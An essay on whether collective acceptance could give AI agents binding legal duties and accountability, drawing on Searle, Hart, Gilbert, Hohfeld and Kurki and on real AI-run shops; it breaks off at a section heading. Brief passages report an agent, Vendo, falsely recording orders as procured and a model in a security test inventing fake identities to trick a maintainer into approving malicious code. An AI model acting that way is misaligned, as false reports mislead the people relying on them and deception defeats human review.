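# Whether collective acceptance could give AI agents binding obligations and accountability

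## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An AI agent is a software system that pursues goals by taking actions, such as buying, contracting or running code, without a human approving each step. Whether such a system could have obligations of its own, and answer for breaking them, is a question for both law and social ontology, the part of philosophy that asks what social things such as money, offices and companies are and how they come to exist. One influential view, which the philosopher John Searle did most to develop, is that they exist through collective acceptance. A group treats a piece of paper as money, or a member as its treasurer, and rights and duties come with the status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* describes an organised institution as, roughly, a structure of roles that human persons occupy, each with its own tasks and rules. Companies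 don't fit this description neatly, since a company can owe money that none of its members owes, and AI agents may fit it even less well. It is unclear whether accepting an agent as the bearer of a duty (the entity whose duty it is) would make the agent owe anything, or would only move the cost of harm from one party to another.

### A delivery of bad parts

Suppose an AI agent manages a company that supplies machine parts. The company's only asset is $100,000 that its owners put in. A buyer asks for parts that meet a safety standard. The agent promises them by email, finds a manufacturer and ships parts that fail the standard. No human at the supplier reads the exchange. The buyer builds the parts into its machines, the machines break, and the buyer loses $5 million.

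Who owed the buyer what, and who answers for the loss? Under ordinary contract law, the supplier owed the parts because the agent made the promise on the supplier's behalf. But the supplier can pay only two cents on each dollar of the loss, and limited liability (the rule that an entity's owners can lose what they put into it but do not owe its debts) normally prevents the buyer from recovering the rest from the owners. The company that developed the underlying AI model never dealt with the buyer. Because the agent chose the parts, some may want a law that makes it responsible. The effect of such a law would depend on what "responsible" means.

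### Owing, paying and answering

An obligation is something one party has to do for another, such as a tenant paying the rent on the first of the month. A party is liable if it can face a legal consequence, usually having to pay, whether or not it did wrong. A party is accountable if others can demand that it explain its conduct and it can face a consequence if the explanation fails. For example, the treasurer of a tennis club has to show the members where the money went, and the members can vote the treasurer out.

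In everyday speech, people often don't distinguish obligation, liability and accountability, because all three so often fall on the same person. A driver who goes through a red light breaks an obligation to other road users, becomes liable for the damage and has to explain the matter to a court. But the three can also occur separately. If an insurer pays for the damage, nobody thinks that the insurer drove badly or asks it to account for the driving. Conversely, a bankrupt debtor owes the whole sum but pays little or none of it. A government minister may have to explain an official's blunder to parliament, and perhaps resign over it, without owing the victims any money.

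The parts of accountability can also occur separately. An insurance policy could pay the buyer in full even if nobody finds out why the agent picked that manufacturer, and a complete log of the agent's steps could fully explain the choice without the buyer receiving any money. When a bill's sponsor promises that it will make AI agents "accountable", it is therefore worth checking which of these the bill provides.

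### Three senses in which a duty can bind an agent

The word "bound" also needs defining. An attributed duty is one that an entity has under accepted rules, whatever the entity is like. For example, a newborn who inherits a house can owe tax on it. If a law made a supplier's managing agent owe buyers parts that meet the promised standard, the agent would have that legal duty from the day the law took effect, with no change to its software.

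A duty is enforceable if breaching it has consequences for the bearer, or for assets set aside for it. The newborn's duty to pay tax is enforceable because the tax authority can collect the money from the inheritance. A duty is action-guiding if the bearer itself can recognise it and treat it as a reason to act. The newborn's duty is not action-guiding in this sense, because the guardian recognises it on the newborn's behalf.

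Attribution has to come first, because without a rule that gives the agent the duty, there is no breach to enforce. An agent that checks parts only because its operator configured it to may behave perfectly while owing the buyer nothing. Once the agent has the duty, enforceability and guidance vary independently, as some changes to the parts case show.

If a statute only attributes the duty to the agent, a buyer who wins in court collects nothing, because the agent has no money. If the agent also cannot tell a good certificate from a bad one, it will ship the same parts again. If the statute also requires a fund of $1 million in the agent's name, the duty becomes enforceable up to that sum, but the agent is no better at reading certificates. If there is no fund, but the agent can notice that a batch fails the standard and holds it back because it promised not to ship such parts, the duty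 guides what the agent does. A buyer whom the agent failed would still have nothing to collect.

People often have unenforced duties of this last sort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of long-standing informal trade between members of different societies that share no laws or enforced rules. There are no formal sanctions, but there are informal ones such as disapproval, which matters to a trader who has to face the same customers next season. It is much less clear how disapproval would affect software.

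Before the sale, an action-guiding duty helps the buyer most, since it might keep the bad parts from leaving the warehouse. After the loss, only an enforceable duty helps. A merely attributed duty can leave the buyer worse off. If the statute puts the duty on the agent instead of the supplier, the buyer's debtor is an agent with no assets rather than a supplier with $100,000.

### Claims, powers and legal persons

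Lawyers have a more exact vocabulary for who owes what to whom. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld developed it in the early twentieth century, after finding that judges used the word "right" for several different relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* illustrates it with a debt. The creditor has a claim to payment, a power to forgive the debt, an immunity against outsiders cancelling it, and a privilege, which is Hohfeld's term for the freedom to collect or not. The table applies the five terms that matter most for AI agents.

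| Term | Meaning | In a loan | In the parts case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | What X has when Y owes X something | The lender's claim to repayment | The buyer's claim to parts that meet the standard |
| Duty | The same relation from Y's side | The borrower's duty to repay | The supplier's duty to deliver such parts |
| Power | The ability to change someone's legal position | The lender can forgive the debt | The agent can commit the supplier by accepting an order |
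| Liability | Exposure to someone else's power | The borrower's debt ends if the lender forgives it | The supplier acquires a duty when the agent accepts |
| Immunity | Protection against such a change | No stranger can cancel the debt | The agent cannot cancel the buyer's claim by announcing that it has lapsed |

Hohfeld uses "liability" as a technical term that is broader than the everyday sense of exposure to paying damages. When people ask who pays, they mean liability in the everyday sense.

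The row on powers matters most. When the agent accepted the order, it used a power, but the resulting duty fell on the supplier. Authority to act for a company is therefore no evidence that the agent itself is bound by anything. A bill could give AI agents broad powers to sign contracts without giving them any duties.

In Hohfeld's scheme, every claim corresponds to a duty held by someone else, so "who owed the buyer?" and "against whom does the buyer have a claim?" are the same question. Some legal philosophers dispute this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Neil MacCormick's example of a law that gives a dead person's children a share of the estate. The children have their right at once, but nobody has the duty to pay them until a court appoints an executor. Lawmakers can accept such a gap when a court will soon fill it. A statute that gave people a right to compensation for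 harm by AI agents, but named nobody to pay it, would leave the same gap with no pending appointment to fill it.

Only a legal person can be a party to these relations. A legal person is an entity to which a legal system assigns rights, duties or both. Human beings are natural persons. All other legal persons are juristic persons. Companies are the most familiar example, but legal systems have also given rights to animals, plants and rivers. A legal person can have rights without duties. For example, a river may be able to sue through a guardian but owe nobody anything. Legal personhood also does not imply a mind. Nobody thinks that registering a company creates a conscious being, and a legislature's decision to make an AI agent a juristic person would not imply any view on whether the agent understands or feels anything.

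### What AI agents do in business now

Agents with much of the parts supplier's authority are already trading. The best documented is Luna, which has run Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, since 10 April 2026. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that the founders of Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account, gave Luna a debit card and told it to make a profit. Luna found the contractors, interviewed the staff and chose the stock. It also bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff lavatory, then listed them as merchandise. The shop lost $13,000 in its first weeks, and by September the $100,000 was down to $60,000, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

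About two weeks after the shop opened, Luna described ordering tinned seafood and greeting cards without prior human approval in *On Running a Real Business*, a post for the shop's blog. Luna also wrote, "If this store fails, it's my failure", but in law the responsibility would fall on others. Three years' rent comes to $270,000, nearly three times the money Luna received, and the landlord's claim for it is against the humans or the company that signed the lease. The staff's claims are against Andon Labs, which formally employs them and guarantees their pay, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. In Hohfeld's terms, Luna exercises something close to a power to commit Andon Labs, and the resulting duties fall on Andon Labs.

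How much Luna decides alone is uncertain. The SFGate reporter wrote that humans still have to rubber-stamp its decisions. The blog post, written partly in reply to someone who had asked for logs separating human from AI decisions, gave a description instead.

An episode from August shows that an agent can be bound in one sense but not in another. Luna had written an attendance policy for the shop and then lost track of it, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training, but for months it took no step under the worker's contract. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and humans at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

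Applying the policy was Luna's job, so Luna had an informal attributed duty to do it. Luna followed the policy fully only after a prompt. The duties a court would enforce, such as paying wages and dismissing people lawfully, belonged to Andon Labs as the employer, and it is hard to say what consequence Luna could have faced for the lapse. One lapse of memory does not prove that agents in general cannot follow rules, and the software has changed since. Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August, but a photograph with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, from 2 December, shows the name Claude Fable 5.2 on the shop's screen.

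Other agents are more like the parts supplier, because outsiders rely on what they report. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes an agent named Mona at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, which obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers, but also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. A third Andon Labs agent, Vendo, took orders from about 25 Fortune journalists ahead of a conference. Lichtenberg reports that it recorded items as procured when it hadn't procured them, then rushed to buy everything the night before. The goods arrived in time. If they had been safety-critical parts, a false entry like that could have accounted for the whole $5 million.

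When several agents run a business together, it can also be unclear which of them has an obligation. Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, uses a network of agents called Steve-001 to run three small digital businesses, with a human owner who approves the most important decisions. During a routine website update, a growth agent assigned the task to an engineering agent, which immediately returned it, and the two kept passing it back and forth. Neither agent took responsibility, and one of them lacked the access to make the change, according to *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026). The network later changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes. If the update had been owed to an outside buyer, the phrase "the agent" would not have identified which agent owed it.

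These experiments are small, and most of the money at stake belongs to the experimenters, but that may change. In September Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, a platform that gives agents email, a phone, banking and a browser so that other people can hand a business over to them. Quinn (2026) reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that a draft Delaware bill would let AI agents serve as legally recognised managers of a new type of company, though nobody had introduced it in the legislature as of 19 November.

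### Five questions for any proposal

A legislator, judge or citizen assessing such a proposal can ask five questions about it, preferably in order, since there is little point in designing a sanction before knowing what has the duty.

1. Whose acceptance creates the obligation? The buyer and the supplier might both treat the agent as the responsible party, and a court might still refuse to.
2. Which duties does the proposal confer, and on what? "The agent" might mean a model, one running copy of it, a whole network, or a name like Luna's that stays the same while the model underneath changes.
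3. Can the agent follow those duties? An agent that cannot recognise the safety standard, or loses track of it between orders, will not keep to it because a statute tells it to.
4. What does a sanction reach? A fine needs money that belongs to the agent or stands behind it, and switching the agent off may cost the agent nothing and its owners a good deal.
5. Who pays? The supplier's funds cover $100,000 of the buyer's loss. If the proposal puts the other $4.9 million on nobody, the buyer bears it.

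## Whose acceptance creates an obligation

Suppose a state passes a law under which the AI agent that manages the parts supplier owes buyers parts that meet the promised standard. Legislators vote for the law and courts apply it, but nobody asks the agent to agree. Whether the agent then owes buyers anything depends on whether the duty requires its agreement. People have some duties without agreeing to them, such as the duty to pay tax, and others only because they agreed, such as the duties of a marriage. A statute can create an AI agent's duties if they are like the duty to pay tax, but if they are like the duties of a marriage, the agent would also have to be capable of agreeing.

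On most philosophical theories that explain institutions through collective acceptance, other people's acceptance of a duty is enough to create it. The clearest exception is Margaret Gilbert's theory.

### A status that other people confer

A twenty-dollar bill, as Searle points out in *Status functions and institutional facts* (2015), works only because people collectively accept it as money, whereas a knife cuts because of its physical structure. Searle calls a role that depends on collective acceptance a status function, and sums up the rules behind it as "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a bill from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing (X) counts as money (Y) in the United States (C). The rights, duties, permissions and authorisations that come with a status are its deontic powers. *Searle on social ontology* (2011) gives the example of a member of the American Philosophical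 Association, who has a right to attend the annual conference because others recognise both the membership and the right.

In *Making the Social World* (2010), Searle argued that people create every such status by a declaration, or by a shared belief that works like one. A declaration makes something true by representing it as true. *A Realer Institutional Reality* (Flynn, 2012) gives the example of a bride and groom who become wife and husband by exchanging vows.

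Accepting a status doesn't require approving of it. Hindriks (2012), in *Collective Acceptance and the Is-Ought Argument*, illustrates this with Al Gore's speech of December 2000, in which Gore strongly disagreed with the Supreme Court's decision in favour of George Bush but accepted it. Hindriks also sets out, step by step, how acceptance could lead to an obligation. Applied to the law on parts suppliers, the argument is as follows:

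1. By definition, a "responsible manager" owes buyers parts that meet the promised standard.
2. A rule about who is a responsible manager is in force in a group if and only if the group collectively accepts it.
3. The people of the state collectively accept the rule that any AI agent on the state's register is a responsible manager.
4. So that rule is in force in the state.
5. The supplier's agent is on the register.
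6. So the agent is a responsible manager, and it owes the buyer such parts.

Hindriks writes the second step as (In G, p) ↔ CA_G(p), where G is the group, p is the rule and CA stands for collective acceptance. The agent's own attitude is not part of the argument. The same is true when a human bears the obligation. For example, a creditor has to take dollar bills as payment for a debt, whatever the creditor thinks of them.

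The third step can be met even if the public has no views on AI agents. Flynn traces Barack Obama's right to command the army to the presidency, the presidency to a vote and a swearing-in, and those to the Constitution, which is valid because people accept it. Similarly, a statute that few voters have heard of can give an agent a duty if people accept the legislature's authority to pass statutes.

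Some statuses are not attached to any physical object. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (2003), an exchange between Barry Smith and John Searle, Smith objects that Searle's formula "X counts as Y" needs an X, and that often there isn't one. A computer record of a bank balance represents money but is not money, and a debt can exist without any paper. Searle concedes the point about computer records. He replies that an obligation continues after the sounds of the promise stop, and that a company "need have no physical realization", since it can be just a set of status functions.

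A legislature can therefore either give duties to something that already exists, such as the software, or create a new bearer of duties that isn't based on a physical object, such as a company, and let the software manage the company. In the second case the duty falls on the company, as it did on the original parts supplier, whatever the software is like.

According to Searle, deontic powers give people reasons to act that do not depend on what they want. Someone who promised to help a friend move house has a reason to turn up even if they would rather stay in bed. As far as Searle knew, only humans can act on such reasons. A dollar bill doesn't need to act on them, because the people who handle it do. A registered agent might be in the same position, in that judges and buyers would act on its duty but the agent would not. Searle, who denied that computers understand anything, would probably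 have expected this. On his theory, the duty would still exist as one that people attribute to the agent.

### Officials who accept and subjects who obey

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought a much smaller group has to accept the rules. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he gave two conditions for a legal system to exist. Officials have to accept the rules for making, identifying and applying laws as standards for their own conduct. Everyone else has to generally obey the laws, but can do so for any reason, including fear.

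An AI agent would be a subject of the legal system. If courts treat a statute that imposes a duty on the agent as valid law, the agent has that legal duty even if nothing in its software corresponds to accepting it, just as a tax evader still owes tax. A single breach would not remove the duty either, because Hart requires only general obedience to the system as a whole.

The philosopher Michael Bratman makes a similar division in his theory of organised institutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, members of a "kernel" intend that everyone should follow the rules, while members of the "penumbra" comply because of the kernel, for instance to avoid sanctions. An AI agent could belong to the penumbra indirectly, if its operator fears the sanctions and configures it to comply.

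### Setting up a rule and meeting its conditions

The word "acceptance" can obscure the difference between setting up a social rule and meeting its conditions. The philosopher Brian Epstein calls the first anchoring and the second grounding. *Epstein on Anchors and Grounds* explains the distinction with Searle's example of a dollar bill. The fact that the bill came from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing grounds its status as money, while collective acceptance anchors the rule that bills from the Bureau are money.

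In the parts case, the legislators' votes and the courts' practice would anchor the rule, while the agent's listing on the register and its email to the buyer would ground the particular duty. An agent can be listed and send an email without accepting anything.

The distinction also explains why marriage seemed so different from tax. A couple must consent to be married, but they did not make the rule that requires their consent. A legislature could set a similar condition for AI agents, for example by registering only those that declare they accept a manager's duties. It would then have to decide what counts as such a declaration from software.

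In *Anchoring versus Grounding*, Epstein defends the distinction against Jonathan Schaffer, who regards anchoring as a kind of grounding. The parts case does not depend on who is right. More important here, Epstein denies in a reply to other critics that collective acceptance adequately explains how anchoring works. If he is right, a rule about AI agents might take hold in some other way, perhaps through habits of dealing with them that nobody decided to adopt.

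*Social Ontology and Social Normativity* (Donohue, 2020) distinguishes the group that anchors a rule from the group the rule covers. It explains obligations as shared prescriptions that people are disposed to back up by monitoring compliance and punishing or blaming those who fail to comply. This suggests a practical way to test a proposed duty, by asking whether anyone would check that the agent complied and react if it didn't.

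### Obligations between parties

Gilbert holds that obligations arise from joint commitment. According to Hindriks, this requires that each party is willing to be committed together with the others, that each openly expresses that willingness, and that all of this is common knowledge among them. Each then owes it to the others to do their part. For instance, once a committee has adopted a view, a member who disagrees in public has to make clear that they are speaking for themselves.

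Gilbert thinks these obligations differ from moral requirements in two ways. First, they are owed to particular people, who have a right to performance. Second, a conflict doesn't cancel them. In one of her examples, Jane is about to help a child with a hurt arm when an elderly woman collapses with an apparent heart attack. The moral requirement to help the child immediately then lapses. A promise doesn't lapse in this way, so someone who makes two incompatible promises has two obligations and will break one of them.

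On this theory, the exchange of emails matters more than the statute. If the agent was willing to be committed and said so, it owed the buyer good parts even before the legislature acted. If it produced the words without being willing, it met only the second condition. The supplier might still have expressed its own willingness through the email, since it set the agent up to take orders, and in that case only the supplier was bound.

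It also seems to follow that a statute could not bind, in Gilbert's sense, an agent that is unwilling or unable to join in accepting it. Joint acceptance of a rule binds the members of the group that accepts it. Judges and citizens could owe it to one another to treat the agent as bound, but the agent would not be a party to that obligation.

The Finnish philosopher Raimo Tuomela takes a position between Gilbert's and Searle's. In *Collective acceptance, social institutions, and social reality*, he argues that some members of a group can accept something on the group's behalf if they act as group members and are collectively committed to what they accept. His best-known example is squirrel pelts, which were money in medieval Finland because the Finns were committed to treating them as money. An AI agent could likewise have a status without being committed to anything itself. Being one of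 the participants would be much harder, because the agent would have to be able to act as a member of the group.

### Rules that it pays to follow

*Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* (Hindriks and Guala, 2014) explains institutions through incentives. In its main example, two people, A and B, each decide whether to use a piece of land. The first number in each cell of the payoff table is A's payoff and the second is B's.

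| | B uses the land | B stays off |
|---|---|---|
| A uses the land | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| A stays off | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both parties use the land, they fight and get nothing. If they follow the rule that whoever arrived first uses it, the first arrival would drop from 2 to 1 by staying off, and the latecomer would drop from 1 to 0 by moving in. The rule persists because each party would lose by breaking it while the other follows it. If each arrives first half the time, each averages 1.5.

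Some animals have similar arrangements. A male speckled wood butterfly that occupies a patch of sunlight nearly always keeps it after a brief skirmish with an intruder. Hindriks and Guala don't count this as an institution, because the butterflies can't represent the rule or invent another. AI agents can do both, since they can write rules down and switch between them.

But they may lack the incentive. Suppose that skipping a proper check of the parts saves $20,000, and that one skipped check in ten leads to a successful claim for $5 million. If the agent owes the money and has none, skipping the check costs it nothing. If the supplier owes it, the supplier can lose only its $100,000, so the expected cost of skipping is $10,000, which is still less than the $20,000 saved. A fund of $1 million would raise the expected cost to $100,000, making it cheaper to check. The agent would also need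 goals that give it a reason to avoid losing the fund. If it has no such goals, the incentives that matter are those of whoever configures it.

Searle rejects this approach. He argues that "Use the land if you arrived first" is an instruction, and that no set of instructions adds up to a right. He also holds that his obligation to keep his promises does not depend on whether other people keep theirs. Hindriks and Guala had already argued that words such as "property" and "owner" are names for sets of ordinary rules. Guala (2015), in *A unified social ontology*, adds that such terms make thinking easier but are not needed to create social reality. On their view, calling an agent a "responsible manager" has no effect unless it changes what somebody does.

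The buyer has some reason to prefer Searle's side. If the supplier can profit by shipping bad parts, the rule against shipping them is not in equilibrium, and that is when the buyer most needs to be able to say that the supplier owed it good parts. Hindriks and Guala's account is better for predicting whether good parts will arrive.

### Where the answers differ

| Theory | Who must accept | What the bearer must be able to do | Verdict on an AI agent |
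|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | The community, at least by accepting the legislature's authority | Nothing, for the duty to exist | Can have a duty by statute |
| Hart | Officials; others need only obey | Nothing, for the duty to exist | Can have a legal duty if courts apply the statute |
| Gilbert | The parties themselves | Be willing to commit, and express it | Bound only if it can be a party |
| Tuomela | Some members, acting for the group | Nothing to have a status; act as a member to take part | Can have a status; doubtful as a participant |
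| Hindriks and Guala | Everyone whose conduct keeps the rule going | Represent the rule and gain by following it | Depends on its goals and on what it can lose |
| Epstein | Whoever anchors the rule, if acceptance is what anchors it | Meet the rule's conditions | Can have a duty if the conditions fit software |

The theories differ most when there is a promise but no statute. On Hart's theory the agent then has no legal duty, while on Gilbert's it might owe the buyer something that a court would not enforce. If there is a statute but the agent cannot commit to anything, it has a legal duty on Hart's theory and owes the buyer nothing on Gilbert's. Hart's theory is the most useful of the six for a legislator, because legislators are concerned with legal duties and officials decide whether those exist.

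Recent papers on AI agents mostly assume that people confer the duties, but they disagree about what this achieves. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a "collectively determined" bundle of obligations. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that when we confer personhood on a river, we are really delegating groups of people to organise in specific ways, and that the resulting person is "a collection of other people". If this is right, a law that makes an agent owe good parts is an instruction to humans, such as a registrar or a trustee who holds the agent's fund. That seems correct about how such a law would operate, but it doesn't follow that one of those humans owes the parts, since a company's debts are not its members' debts.

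Engineers already build systems in which agents have obligations that hold only inside the system. *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (2026) describes a design in which obligations pass between humans and AI agents as recorded tokens, under the same rules, but legal responsibility stays with legal entities. Everyone in such a system could accept that the agent owes a delivery, while every court would hold the company responsible for it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes an architecture that attaches every obligation to a legal person. It could attach obligations to agents if the law recognised them, but for now its registry would reject an agent without a clear owner.

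AI agents might also be among those who accept a norm. Skyfall AI's network, for example, changed its own rules for settling disputes. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) distinguishes following a norm from endorsing it, and defines complete acceptance in terms of both. The network may well follow its new rule, but it is hard to tell whether anything in it endorses the rule. Comparing AI agents with animals helps only a little. *Evolutionarily Primitive Social Entities* (2026) argues that Searle's conditions for collective intentionality, the capacity to share attitudes such as intentions, are too demanding for creatures without language. AI agents have language, but they may not have the attitudes.

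### Can acceptance create a moral duty?

Miller (2005) objects in *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality* that acceptance cannot be the source of all rights and duties. If human rights exist only because a society accepts them, a society that never respects them has no human rights to violate. Miller also thinks listeners have a moral right to have speakers aim at the truth, whatever the community accepts. If so, the buyer had a moral claim to an honest description of the parts before any legislature considered AI agents.

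One reply is that Searle's theory concerns institutional duties, not moral ones. Critics answer that such duties then resemble the duty to pay Monopoly money for landing on Park Place. Flynn distinguishes two ways of defending a rule. We can validate it by pointing to other accepted rules, such as those for passing statutes, or justify it by pointing to something that people believe to be true independently of their institutions. Acceptance can validate a duty of AI agents without justifying it.

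Tuomela and the philosopher Kirk Ludwig reply more boldly that collective acceptance involves an explicit or implicit agreement and so binds people much as a promise does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there is typically no explicit agreement and little evidence that implicit ones are common. The reply is weaker still for an AI agent, which was probably not a party to any such agreement.

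Miller's objection seems right about moral duties, but it does not apply to legal ones. It also means that if the people who deployed the agent had a moral duty not to sell dangerous parts, a statute that puts the legal duty on the agent does not release them from the moral one, though they may be tempted to think it does.

Miller also argues that being a surgeon takes competence as well as accreditation. He imagines a fully accredited surgeon who cannot operate and leaves the work to colleagues. Miller accepts that this person has all the rights and duties of a surgeon, but denies that he is one. By the same reasoning, a registered agent that cannot tell good parts from bad would have a manager's duties without really being a manager. Something can also serve a function without the formal status, as when people trade with shells that no rule makes into money.

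### Is going along with a rule enough?

The second step of the argument about the responsible manager assumes that a rule is in force whenever a group accepts it. Hindriks objects that Searle's account doesn't explain why acceptance should bind anyone. In *Restructuring Searle's Making the Social World* (2013), he concludes that the normative side of institutions needs collective commitment.

Buyers of machine parts might all tick a box naming the seller's AI agent as the responsible party because the order form won't go through otherwise. They would be going along with the arrangement, but it is doubtful that they or the agent would have committed themselves to anything.

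Gilbert's theory provides the commitment, but it also makes the contrast less clear because, as Hindriks reports, Gilbert thinks that merely going along with a rule is often enough to incur its obligations. This presumably depends on whether others can reasonably take the conduct as a sign of willingness, and ticking a compulsory box is weak evidence of willingness.

Bratman would look to morality for what is missing. He argues that shared intentions create obligations only when combined with the value of assurance. Under a principle he borrows from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, if A assures B that she will do something, A must do it unless B releases her or she has a special justification. The buyer in the parts case received an assurance, but the principle does not settle whether it came from the agent or the supplier.

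On Hart's theory, duties under a statute require judges to be committed to applying valid law, which they normally are, so the buyers' attitudes to a particular rule matter much less. Hindriks's complaint is stronger where there is no statute. A trade custom of blaming the agent when parts fail would not be enough to give the agent an obligation.

### How acceptance fails

Officials can keep a rule that the public ignores. Hindriks and Guala mention a French law of 1799 that forbade women to wear trousers. It was still formally in force in 2010, when ten ministers proposed to repeal it, although nobody had tried to enforce it for a long time. They also discuss American highways with a 65 mph limit, where many people drive at up to 75 and the police let them. Miller describes a currency that keeps its official status after an economic collapse, though very few people will take it.

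A law on responsible AI agents could fail in the same way. Courts would apply it if asked, but few people would ask them to, because buyers would insist on a guarantee from a human or a parent company before ordering. Contract clauses requiring such guarantees would be the first sign of this failure. The landlord of Luna's shop already has similar protection because humans signed the lease.

Private parties can also accept a status that officials reject. In his exchange with Searle, Smith imagines a murderer who hides the owner's body, alters the land register and passes for the owner of the house. Everyone counts him as the owner, but he isn't. Searle replies that we can say so only because we accept certain criteria of ownership, and those criteria prevail over what people believe in this case. If the buyer and the supplier agree by email that the agent alone is responsible, a court will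 likewise apply the law's criteria, and the parties will learn the result only after the machines have broken. The court might still hold the supplier to the contract, or it might read the emails as the buyer's waiver of any claim against the supplier, which would leave the buyer with nobody to sue.

Finally, one jurisdiction may accept a status that another rejects. Smith's examples include land that both India and China claim, and houses in the former East Germany claimed by three groups: people who bought them from the East German government, refugees who had owned them before that, and Jewish families who had fled in the 1930s. Searle answered that judges and lawyers settle such disputes, "and in the end perhaps" armies and political movements. His theory explains what the parties disagree about, but not who should win.

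AI agents are likely to meet this problem early. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites the legal scholar Baeyaert, who observes that jurisdictions are reluctant to give AI formal legal status and that the European Union has withdrawn its "electronic personhood" proposal. Andon Labs already has agents running businesses in California and Sweden. Suppose a parts supplier's home state treats the supplier's agent as the debtor, and a Swedish buyer sues the supplier in Sweden. The Swedish court might treat the agent as the supplier's tool and order the supplier to pay. A court in the supplier's home state might then decline to enforce the order, because under its own law the supplier owes nothing. The buyer could not collect on its judgment against the supplier, and its own courts would not recognise the agent it has a claim against.

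## Which duties and rights a status contains, and which agent holds them

A court that accepts the supplier's agent as a legal person still has to know which duties and rights that status includes. The agent might have a duty to supply buyers with good parts but own nothing, or it might have a bank account from which no injured buyer can collect. The court also has to know what "the agent" refers to, because by the time of the trial the operator may have updated the software, copied it or switched to another company's model.

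### A bundle with separable parts

Legal persons are usually defined as anything that has rights or duties. The legal philosopher Visa Kurki calls this definition the Orthodox View and thinks it classifies entities wrongly. If rights protect interests, as one theory holds, then a foetus that the law protects against some forms of abortion has rights and is already a legal person. If a right is instead a power to control someone else's duty, then infants have no rights and are not legal persons. *Why Things Can Hold Rights* points out that most lawyers would reject both results.

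In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, Kurki (2019) imagines a Robot Welfare Act that bans cruelty to household robots. If the robots matter in their own right, the Act gives them rights, but people can still own them. Kurki doubts that these rights would make them legal persons. They would probably qualify if nobody could own them and the law treated an attempt to shut one down as attempted homicide.

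On Kurki's Bundle Theory, legal personhood consists of many separate "incidents", such as owning property, making contracts and answering for crimes, and an entity can have more or fewer of them. Passive personhood consists of protections. Infants have it, though Kurki notes in *Legal Personhood* (2023) that other people have to administer their rights. Active personhood is the capacity to act in law, and onerous personhood is responsibility for what one does. A legal system can impose responsibility without granting protections. In the American South before the Civil War, the law treated enslaved people as property but held them criminally responsible.

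*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) separates having rights and duties from creating them by one's own acts. A child can have both but usually can't create them by signing a contract. Luna is in the opposite position, since it can commit Andon Labs but has no legal duties of its own.

Kurki also rates arrangements for AI on two scales. Separateness is how far the agent's money and debts are separate from its owner's, and independency is how far the agent can act without supervision. The software that trades shares for an investment bank scores low on both, because every trade is the bank's, made with the bank's money. If the bank instead let the software run a subsidiary, the subsidiary's creditors could not reach the bank's funds. The bank could still close the subsidiary, though, and a board might be able to cancel large trades afterwards. Even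 then, Kurki would not call the software a legal person. The arrangement would only extend the bank's legal personhood, because the bank, as sole owner, could end it at any moment.

These scales help in reading a bill, because its sponsors may call an agent "autonomous" and leave the reader to assume that it has its own money. The parts supplier's agent is highly independent, since no human reads its emails, but it has no separate funds.

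*Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems* (Mocanu, 2022) uses the theory to examine the idea of giving AI systems partial legal capacity, a concept taken from German civil law.

### Solum's artificial trustee

A trustee holds property and manages it for someone else's benefit. In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, Solum (1992) asked whether an AI could do this job, and imagined it taking over in three stages. At first the program invests the money, pays the beneficiaries and files the tax return, while a human makes the final decisions. Later the program invests better than people do, so those who set up trusts instruct the human to follow its advice, and one human signs the papers for thousands of trusts. Finally, someone setting up a trust leaves the human out, to save the fee or prevent embezzlement.

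One of two objections Solum considers is that a trustee must make good any loss it causes through carelessness, and an AI has no money. Solum replies that it could buy insurance, perhaps for less than a human trustee would pay. Insurance may not cover deliberate wrongdoing, and nobody can jail a program, but Solum assumes that his trustee could not steal. In a footnote he allows that a more sophisticated AI might commit crimes on its own initiative. A later security test that Fourie describes supports the footnote more than the assumption. In the test, run by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, an unreleased Anthropic model, Mythos 5, invented several fake identities and tried to trick a software maintainer into approving malicious code.

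The other objection is that trustees need judgment. Solum takes an example from the American Law Institute's restatement of trust law, in which a trustee has instructions to buy Imperial Russian bonds and then the revolution comes. A program might keep buying them and treat the low price as a bargain. A trustee may also have to be fair to both a beneficiary who needs income now and another who inherits the capital later, or decide whether to settle a lawsuit. Solum suggests avoiding some of these problems by drafting narrow trusts, for example with a single beneficiary, and by bringing in a human when someone sues.

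His approach works for other duties too. A legislator can ask which duties an AI is competent to perform instead of whether it is a person. The parts supplier's agent might be able to take on a duty to ship by a certain date, but not a duty to judge whether an unfamiliar foreign certificate is equivalent to the promised standard.

Solum also answers the legal scholar John Chipman Gray, who saw little point in giving a duty to a thing that can't understand it. Solum writes that if the law makes a tree liable for damage from its falling branches, someone will have the tree trimmed.

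### Personhood as an address with obligations attached

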